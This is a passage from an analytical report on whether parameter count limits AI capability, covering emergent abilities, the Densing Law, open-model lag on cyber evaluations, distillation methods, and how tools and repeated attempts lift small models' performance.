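In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, reported a similar threshold for language models. The researchers gave models a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, then asked a new question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. It did not help the 8-billion-parameter version, which stayed below 5%. They concluded that the method helped only models of about 100 billion parameters or more.

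*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending the trend from small models would not have predicted such an ability. If abilities do appear only above a certain size, a threshold below that size looks like a sound safety rule.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each token right scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic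 answers, the jumps in OpenAI's GPT-3 models became smooth curves.

This objection has limited force for safety. Someone who needs a working procedure gets little from one that is 80% right at each of ten steps, so the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one. The objection does show that the model size at which an ability seems to jump depends partly on the test. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that larger models performed better.

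The 100-billion-parameter threshold reported in 2022 did not last, because it depended on the training methods of the time. In 2025 Microsoft reported that Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 88.6% of GSM8K problems, far more than PaLM had with about 140 times as many parameters. Part of that gain may come from familiarity, because the problems had been public since 2021 and developers train on many similar ones. Even with a generous allowance for this, Phi-4-mini scored well above what the threshold implied was possible at its size.

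### The cognitive core

If skill takes up much less space than facts, a developer could drop most of the facts and keep the skill. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls the result a cognitive core. A forum post, *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, quotes him describing it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* quotes a podcast in which Karpathy imagined a productive conversation with a one-billion-parameter model that looks up facts and can detect when it needs to. He estimated that this was 20 years away.

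Karpathy does not think developers can get such a core simply by training a small model on ordinary text. In 2024 he wrote, in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A model that learns to predict arbitrary internet text is rewarded for memorizing it. He argued that models therefore have to get larger before they can get smaller, because it takes a large model to rewrite the data into a form that teaches thinking without the unneeded knowledge. If Karpathy is right, a small model's size is a poor guide to its ability, since much depends on the larger models that helped prepare its training data.

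The opposing view is that reasoning depends on broad knowledge and therefore on size. Everyday evidence favors this view. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke observes that models with more parameters generally answer more accurately, solve problems more elegantly, and stay coherent for longer while using tools. One reason to expect this is that a model can't always look up the knowledge it lacks. For example, a geometry problem may be easy to solve with a theorem from algebra, but a model that never learned the theorem can't look it up, because nothing in the problem's wording suggests it.

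Evidence from models of known size is mixed. In Bojie Li's results, science scores rose while recall of obscure facts stayed flat, which suggests that skill can grow without more stored facts. But OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model did worse than the larger one in science and medicine.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much knowledge reasoning needs. Karpathy's core would still know a great deal, since a billion parameters can store the contents of many textbooks. To show that a model of that size can't reason broadly, a defender of the size argument would have to establish that broad reasoning needs more knowledge than the model can hold. No experiment has done this. The direct test would be to train models of equal size on the same reasoning material with different amounts of factual text, then compare them on problems from fields they had not practiced.

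### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

Very small models have already achieved strong results, though these don't settle the dispute. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters that solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models of the time scored lower, including DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although according to the paper they had more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

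The model reuses its few parameters many times. It keeps the question, a current answer and a block of working numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working numbers several times, then uses them to revise the answer. As the cup problem suggests, repeating a small computation can replace a long stack of separate layers. The ARC Prize organizers gave the paper first place among the year's papers, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

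The model's range is very narrow. It is not a language model and cannot read instructions, and it would have to be retrained to do a different job. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that developers train such models from scratch on the competition's own tasks, whereas earlier entrants had started from pretrained models with billions of parameters. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) adds that the training relied on heavy data augmentation, using many altered copies of each puzzle. The network also uses task embeddings, lists of learned numbers that stand for particular puzzles, in addition to its 7 million parameters.

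A model this narrow shows that a high score on a test of abstract reasoning does not require a large model. It does not refute the premise that general competence needs many parameters, because it lacks general competence. It also shows that a high score on a benchmark for general reasoning may be weak evidence of generality when the developer has trained the model for that benchmark alone.

### Whether anyone has found a lower limit

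Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the size of a model with general competence. Lower limits do exist for Turing machines. Neary and Woods report proofs that no machine with 2 states and 2 symbols, or with 3 states and 2 symbols, is universal if one rule is reserved for halting. Such a proof has to cover every machine of the given size and show that a general method can predict whether it will halt, which is impossible for a universal machine. These limits rule out only machines with a few entries in their rule tables.

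A comparable proof for AI would first have to define general competence as a set of tasks with a required accuracy and a time limit. Without the time limit, a tiny program running Levin's search would qualify. The proof would also have to specify what the prompt and the surrounding software may supply, since a universal machine gets its abilities from them. It would then have to rule out every possible setting of the parameters, including those that no known training method could find.

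A counting argument easily proves a minimum number of parameters for storing facts drawn at random, but no one is close to proving one for skills with present mathematics. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is unknown whether circuits of constant depth with majority gates, the class that contains transformers that answer immediately, can solve every efficiently solvable problem. Almost everyone believes they can't, but no one can prove it. Allowing programs unlimited running time doesn't make a minimum provable either. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for every consistent system of axioms there is a length such that the system cannot prove that any particular string, including a list of benchmark answers, requires a program longer than that.

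That leaves experiments, which can only lower the known minimum, as when the record for trained adders fell from 1,644 parameters to 62.

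## How smaller models come to match larger ones

Contestants shrank the trained adder by finding better ways to train the same kind of network. Developers of language models have done much the same on a larger scale. On common benchmarks, a new model often matches the score of a model ten times its size from a year earlier, so the limits of today's small models may not apply to models of the same size next year.

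### Capability density

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing compare models by capability density, which is roughly the amount of measured ability a model has for each parameter. Ability has no natural unit, so they express it as a size. They trained a family of reference models, and for any other model they ask how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. They then divide by the model's actual size:

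density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) ÷ (parameters the model has)

The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

The researchers rarely have a reference model of exactly the right size, so they estimate the size from two fitted curves. One curve relates size to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text of the test. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it has the form

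L = a/N^α + b/D^β

where a, b, α and β are constants fitted to the reference models. Loss falls as the model or its training data grows, but by less and less. The other curve is S-shaped and relates loss to the benchmark score. To get a model's density, the researchers work backward from its score to a loss, and from that loss to a value of N for a fixed amount of training data. They checked the S-shaped curve by fitting it to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions fairly well.

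They applied the method to open base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. In 2024, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and the team's own MiniCPM-3 with 4 billion both reached about 3. The researchers then took the highest density at each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

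ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, an early version of the work found A ≈ 0.0073, so density doubled every ln(2)/0.0073 ≈ 95 days, or a little over three months. Later versions used more models and found slightly slower growth. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a doubling time of about 3.3 months, based on 29 models. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives the latest figure, 3.5 months, based on 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025.

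Under the Densing Law, a model's capability per parameter, called its density, doubles every 3.5 months, which is almost elevenfold growth in a year. At that rate, a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 9 billion in a year and less than 1 billion in two. This affects how long any legal threshold based on size could last. Li tested the law against recall of obscure facts.

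The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because at the same rate a model with 10 billion parameters would shrink to a single parameter in under ten years. Nobody has shown where it will stop, and the limit probably differs from one ability to another.

The law also describes only the densest model at each date. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was among the strongest open models of its time but not among the densest. The Tsinghua researchers think developers of very large models usually lack the data and computation to train them as thoroughly as small ones. Part of the increase in density may therefore come from small models getting closer to the capability their size already allowed.

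### Other measures of the trend

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, measured the trend from benchmark scores rather than reference models or loss curves. He downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks covering instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each date, he took all the models above a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below.

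The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. This closely matches the Densing Law, although both studies rely on public benchmarks. Puri found that the required size fell at every score level from 30% to 50%, with similar declines when he used each benchmark separately. But 35% was modest even then, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. The newest Llama release he included, version 3.3, came out in December 2024, so his data may not cover much after that.

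In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated that models that fit on one gaming graphics card match the best models of any size after a delay of 6 to 12 months. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Epoch's data include scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The table pairs each of four small models with the earliest leading model in the data that scored at least as high.

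| Small model | Parameters | Released | Score | Leading model | Released | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 14 billion | April 2024 | 33% | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% | 9 months |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 billion | September 2024 | 47% | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% | 7 months |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | 33 billion | January 2025 | 62% | o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | 62% | 4 months |
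| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | July 2025 | 74% | o1 | December 2024 | 75% | 7 months |

The delay on a single benchmark varied, but it did not lengthen over these two years, even though the leading models improved quickly. All four small models have at most 33 billion parameters, but the later three are more than twice the size of the first, so their higher scores may come partly from their size.

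The pattern continued in February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 17.5 GB, which fits in the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Opus 4.1, a flagship model Anthropic released in August 2025, has nearly the same score, 144.7. However, OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147.3 in April 2025, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind the frontier, near the long end of Epoch's earlier range.

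Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion total parameters scored 145.8 on the index in July 2025. Seven months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored almost the same with about one-seventh as many parameters. At the Densing Law's rate, the parameter count would have fallen fourfold in that time. This is only one pair of models, and each score is uncertain by several points, but the comparison gives no sign that Puri's trend had slowed by early 2026.

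Evidence from engineering is less precise. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on mechanical tasks, such as choosing the right components for a simulation. Models from 2026 consistently did better than earlier ones, and some models specialized in coding outperformed much larger models of the same period. Open models took 6 to 12 months to match the performance of proprietary ones.

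### Tuning to the benchmarks

A small model can score well because its developer trained it for the test. Developers can add practice questions that resemble a benchmark's, or keep the version of the model that scores best on it. This focus helps a small model a lot because it has little spare capacity, but its scores would then overstate how well it does on unfamiliar work. Puri acknowledges that many people suspect developers of training for benchmarks. Epoch considers small open models more likely than others to be optimized for particular benchmarks, and says they may take somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months to catch up in practical use.

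Some scores in Epoch's data fit this suspicion. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60%. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, Hunyuan 4B scored 52% and Claude 77%. Tuning may explain the difference, or it may be that MMLU-Pro covers more subjects and so depends more on broad knowledge, which is hard to fit into 4 billion parameters. Either way, the small model matched the large one on a narrower range of work than the GPQA Diamond score alone suggests.

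A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B. They sometimes chose Qwen, the smaller model, because it automated a lot of boring work well, but they found that it needed close supervision.

The objection weakens the evidence for a precise rate, but it gives little support to the claim that small size guarantees limited capability. To rely on size, a developer would need to know that small models' gains are all illusory, or at least that they don't include any dangerous ability. A model tuned to a benchmark has still learned to answer that benchmark's questions, and someone who wanted a model for one harmful task could tune it to that task in the same way.

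### How far open models trail

Using tests that developers have had less chance to practice on also reduces the effect of tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. These open models are not small, but how far they lag behind proprietary models matters for small models because people can lower the open models' precision or use them to train something smaller.

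AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for an expert with more than ten years' experience. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

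AISI also tested models on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Overall, it estimates a delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models it tested through most of 2025. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

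A delay in months does not measure how large the difference in ability is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

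The delay is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI estimated it at three months on average in October 2025 and, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), at four months for the period since January 2026. The delay has varied by a few months across these measurements, and none of them suggests that open models take long to match an ability of a leading proprietary model.

### Why the same size does more

Better data is one reason that models of a given size improve. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium and Phi-4 both have about 14 billion parameters. Phi-3 Medium scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, and less than eight months later Phi-4 scored 57.5%. Much of the data Microsoft trains them on is textbook-like material written by other models, so that fewer parameters go toward memorizing web pages of little use.

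Developers also train models for longer. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion carefully cleaned ones. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study calculated that the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data was to use roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch found that recent open models use about 20 times more data than that for each active parameter, and that the ratio has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. This is an inefficient way to get the best score from a given training budget, but it makes sense for a developer who expects millions of users, because each answer from a small model costs less.

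Reinforcement learning raised scores further from late 2024. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding exercises with tests. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B this way, starting from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. In Epoch's data, QwQ-32B scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, against 47% for the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 32B. On Artificial Analysis's index of several tests, QwQ-32B scored 48 and the Qwen2.5 model 26. Part of the improvement comes from learning to write out long reasoning before answering, which uses more compute at test time but no additional parameters.

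Changes in architecture mainly reduce the number of active parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba released two reasoning models of nearly equal total size. Qwen3 32B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 3 billion. The mixture-of-experts model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, against 67% for Qwen3 32B, and 78% on MMLU-Pro, against 80%. It scored only a few points lower with about a tenth of the active parameters, but the developer still had to store nearly as many parameters in total.

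Quantization lets a model run on machines with less memory, but it does not raise capability density, because it leaves the parameter count unchanged. A model with 33 billion parameters needs twice the memory of the gaming card in Epoch's estimate at 16 bits per parameter, but only about half the card's memory at 4 bits. A quantized copy may do slightly worse than the original, so some published scores are higher than a person would get from the copy they run at home.

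Specialized training data can outweigh a difference in size within one field. In *SteuerLLM*, a 28-billion-parameter model built for German tax law scored 28% on a test of the subject, while Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, scored 19%. Within a family, larger models often scored higher, but size did not reliably predict scores across families, whose models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters.

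Tan and colleagues make a stronger claim about computer security, which is that models above a certain size get worse at spotting attacks. They argue that a large model is good at guessing what a damaged or unusual input was meant to be, so it corrects the anomaly that gives the attack away. In their experiment with 12 models, scores on a set of security tasks rose with size and then fell. The evidence is slight. The models came from different developers and had different training data, so something other than size could have produced the peak, and Tan and colleagues assumed the formula that predicts a peak instead of deriving it. Their tasks also tested judging whether something is safe, and the ability to carry out an attack may not follow the same pattern.

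### Three ways to distill a model

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Those outputs reflect the useful patterns the teacher has already learned from its data, so the student doesn't have to repeat the whole process of finding them.

In the original form, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google made popular in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

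pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary calculation, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a raw score of 6, "sofa" 4 and "moon" 0. If these are the only words considered, their probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2% at T = 1, and 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% at T = 2.

Ordinary training would tell the student only that the next word was "mat". The teacher's probabilities also tell it that "sofa" would have been reasonable and "moon" much less so. Each example therefore carries more information, and the higher temperature makes the differences between unlikely words large enough for the student to learn from. If q stands for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's, the training loss is

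loss = (1 − λ) × (−log q(correct token), at T = 1) + λ × T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), at temperature T

The first part is the ordinary penalty for a low probability on the correct token. The sum in the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to balance the two parts. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections from the second part by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² keeps the balance the same at any temperature.

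This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer can always get from an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to proprietary models usually provide the text but few or none of the probabilities. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

Training on the teacher's written reasoning avoids both requirements because it needs only text. A developer asks the teacher to solve many problems step by step, often discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. A written solution of 5,000 tokens can show the student how to break the problem up, check a result and go back after a mistake, while a bare answer shows only the result.

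A student model that learns only from the teacher's text is never trained on its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each step of a solution of writing something the teacher would not have written, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once over 100 steps. From then on, it is continuing a kind of text it has never trained on.

The remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own attempts and the teacher grades them. The student writes a solution. At every token, the teacher calculates which next tokens it would have considered likely after the same text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

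Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

at each position. The order of p and q is reversed from the earlier formula. The earlier order penalizes the student for neglecting anything the teacher considers likely, which can make a small model spread its probability too thinly. The reversed order penalizes it for favoring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student can settle on a few good ways to continue. A simpler version has the teacher give one grade to the whole solution, which serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Alibaba used token-by-token grading to train smaller members of its Qwen3 family.

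### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion total parameters. It also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples of R1's written text. The training did not use the probabilities R1 assigned to possible words. Epoch's data include scores for two of these smaller models and for a newer one, from May 2025, trained on the output of an updated R1.

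| Model | Parameters | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, without R1's examples | 15 billion | September 2024 | not listed | 64% | not listed |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 15 billion | January 2025 | 48% | 74% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, without R1's examples | 33 billion | September 2024 | 47% | 70% | 26 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 33 billion | January 2025 | 62% | 74% | 41 |
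| R1-0528 student, Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | May 2025 | 61% | 74% | 42 |

The 32B student gained 15 points on GPQA Diamond with no increase in parameters. The comparison is not exact, because the Qwen2.5 scores belong to versions that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, while DeepSeek started from the untuned base models. Four months later, the 8B student matched the 32B student on all three measures with a quarter of the parameters. That is about twice the Densing Law's rate, though the 8B student started from a better base model and learned from a better teacher.

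Distillation can also work with very little text. A group from Stanford University and other institutions made a model called s1 by training Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. In Epoch's data, s1 scored almost 60% on GPQA Diamond. A later version, s1.1, used reasoning from R1 on the same problems and reached almost 64%, slightly above DeepSeek's own 32B student. A thousand worked solutions cannot contain much science, so Qwen2.5 32B probably had most of the knowledge it needed already and learned from the examples to use it in longer chains of reasoning. A test of the model before this training would have underestimated what it could do after a small and cheap modification.

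Distillation doesn't always make a model denser than its teacher. The Tsinghua researchers compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from. The compressed models included Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, made by cutting parts out of an 8-billion-parameter model and distilling what remained. Only Google's Gemma 2 9B, distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model, had a higher density than the original. The researchers suspect that the other models weren't trained for long enough after compression.

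### What transfers poorly

Rare facts are the main thing a student fails to inherit, because stored facts do not compress as procedural skill does.

Distillation adds a practical obstacle to this theoretical one, because the student can learn only what the teacher's training examples contain. Eight hundred thousand solutions to mathematics and coding problems will mention few small towns or minor researchers, even if the teacher has stored facts about thousands of them. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities doesn't change this, since those probabilities cover only the texts the developer chose. Li also cites research in which models lost some stored facts during successive stages of fine-tuning, so a student may have slightly fewer facts stored after distillation than before.

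It is less clear whether distilled models inherit a teacher's ability on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks but failed at the most difficult exploits, where the leading American models did much better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. If so, Kimi K3 may have learned to imitate common solutions without learning how to find new ones. The gap could equally reflect differences in computing budgets or training data, and nobody outside Moonshot AI can tell which explanation is right.

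Poor transfer from teacher to student is mostly an obstacle to building a small model with shallow knowledge of every field. It is less of an obstacle to building a specialist, because a developer can use the teacher to generate examples from one field, including its obscure facts, and a model with a few billion parameters has room for that field's literature.

### What a student's size leaves out

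A student model's parameter count does not include its teacher's. The newest R1 student has 8.2 billion parameters, and the model that generated its training data has about 80 times as many. Someone who had only the student's file could not tell from its size that its reasoning came from a much larger model.

Training compute can mislead in the same way. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If DeepSeek gave the 8B student 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, as it might have done for the earlier students, a single pass through them would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. Epoch estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4 × 10^24, or 20,000 times as many. Alibaba used far more compute to train the student's base model than the distillation took, but even counting that leaves out the compute used for R1. The compute needed to write the examples is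 also easy to overlook. R1 uses about 37 billion active parameters per token, with two operations for each, so writing 4 billion tokens of solutions would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, more than training the student on them.

The first group to reach an ability usually spends heavily on failed experiments and on a larger model than the ability turns out to need. Others can then train smaller models to copy that model's behavior from its text, at a small fraction of the cost. A survey of small models made before they have been trained this way will therefore underestimate what models of the same size can soon do.

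Outsiders may be able to detect some of this history. Li compared models' wrong answers to questions about obscure facts. Two unrelated models seldom invent the same false founding year, so a high rate of shared errors suggests a common origin. He used this to distinguish models that share parameters, models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, and models trained from scratch. He also cites a method that detects distillation with more than 94% accuracy from the traces a mixture-of-experts teacher leaves in its student. Such tests can suggest that a small model had a particular teacher, but they do not measure how much of the teacher's ability it acquired.

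## What tools, longer computation and other models add to a small model

Most of the comparisons so far have been between models answering alone, but people usually deploy a model with scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that gives the model tools and memory, divides up its tasks and lets it make repeated attempts. The size argument holds only if a deployed system can do no more than its parameters allow. It fails if scaffolding can add abilities that the parameters lack. Each kind of scaffolding raises a different limit, and some raise it less than one might expect.

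### Search and code

Retrieval lets a small model use facts it has not memorized. The software sends a query to a search engine or an index of documents, then puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. English Wikipedia is too large for a model with one billion parameters to memorize, but its text takes up only about 27 GB as a plain file, which fits on an ordinary phone. A small model can therefore look up facts it did not learn in training even without an internet connection, if the documents are stored on the same disk.

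Giving a small model access to facts does not ensure that it can use them. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without search and a Python interpreter on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require finding facts and reasoning over them. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 24.2% alone and 26.5% with the tools. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 32.4% to 42.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 from 66.3% to 74.0%. The small model gained least, although it could search the same sources. To use a search engine, a model has to work out what to look up, pick the useful passage and combine it with others, and retrieval doesn't supply these procedural skills. The paper only prompted Qwen3-8B to use the tools, so the result is weak evidence of what a model of that size could do after training on search.

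Code execution lifts the limit on exact calculation. The model writes a program, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the output goes back into the prompt. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that when leading models write out the moves themselves, they usually succeed with up to five or six disks and then fail almost completely. Yet a program of a few lines prints all the moves for 20 disks, so a model that can write it doesn't need to be accurate over a million steps.

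But a code interpreter will run a mistaken program as well as a correct one. Finding an approach is often the main difficulty in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Search and code tools together raised Qwen3-8B's score on it from 3.2% to only 4.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 23.4% to 35.1%. Tools can therefore widen the gap between small and large models as well as narrow it. This gives the size argument some support, but the argument requires an absolute limit on what a small system can do. A small model may reach a dangerous level of capability while still trailing a large one.

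### More attempts at each question

With more compute at test time, a model can do better than its first try. One method is longer reasoning, which accounts for the gains of gpt-oss-20b on contest mathematics. Another is to generate many answers and choose among them.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 high-school competition problems. They fine-tuned the smaller model to revise its own answers. They also trained a checker to score each step of a solution, so that the software could drop bad solutions before finishing them. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model got them right, and used the method that worked best at each level.

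To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total amount of computation, including training. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as writing an answer, so a developer who trains the smaller model can spend large savings on answers. Let R be the number of tokens the model will write in use, divided by the number it trained on. The smaller model can then use

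14 + 3 × (14 − 1)/R

times as much computation per answer as it would for a single attempt. If R is 0.16, the multiple is about 258. If R is 22, as it might be for a popular product, the multiple is only about 16.

With the larger allowance, the smaller model beat the larger one on easy and medium problems and on some hard ones. With the smaller allowance, it did so mostly on easy problems. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems, which the model almost never solved in a single attempt. Snell and colleagues did not count the computation used to judge each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 trial answers per problem. When assessing safety, however, the budget comparison can understate what a small model can do, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it and can use as much computation on each question as their hardware and patience allow.

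*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Meta's Llama models on 500 mathematics problems. A model with one billion parameters scored 26.0% when it answered once and 39.0% when the software took a majority vote over many answers. It reached 66.2% with a checker that scored individual steps, and 72.2% with a budget of 512 attempts. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 71.4%.

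The 405-billion-parameter model answered only once, without a checker. Larger models also gained from repeated attempts and a checker, though less than small ones did. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters rose from 83.8% to 91.8%, so the 405-billion-parameter model would probably have regained its lead with the same help. On the harder AIME problems from 2024, it scored 23.3%, while the one-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% with fewer attempts and 10.0% with 512, so the additional attempts did not help there. The set has only 30 problems, which is too few to measure such differences precisely.

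The checker is also a model, so its parameters add to the system's total. Liu and colleagues tested checkers with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They also used a 32-billion-parameter model to extract the small model's final answers, because the small model often failed to put them in the required format. A system described as having one billion parameters may therefore depend on several times as many.

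A three-billion-parameter model gives better evidence. It scored 75.6% on the 500 problems and 30.0% on AIME, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter model on both, and used about 72% as much arithmetic for its answers. Repeated computation substituted for parameters here. But the study covered only mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong and developers have trained good checkers. Liu and colleagues list coding and chemistry as future work.

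### How errors grow over a long task

Many of the tasks that worry people about AI take a long series of steps, such as breaking into a network or running a fraud. Small models are at a disadvantage here because even a low error rate builds up. Suppose a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, every step has to be right, and nothing corrects a mistake. A task of 100 steps then succeeds with probability

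0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% of the time. A task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A better model that is right 99.9% of the time would complete the 100-step task about 90% of the time. A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference over a whole task, which is one reason to expect size to matter more for long tasks than for short questions.

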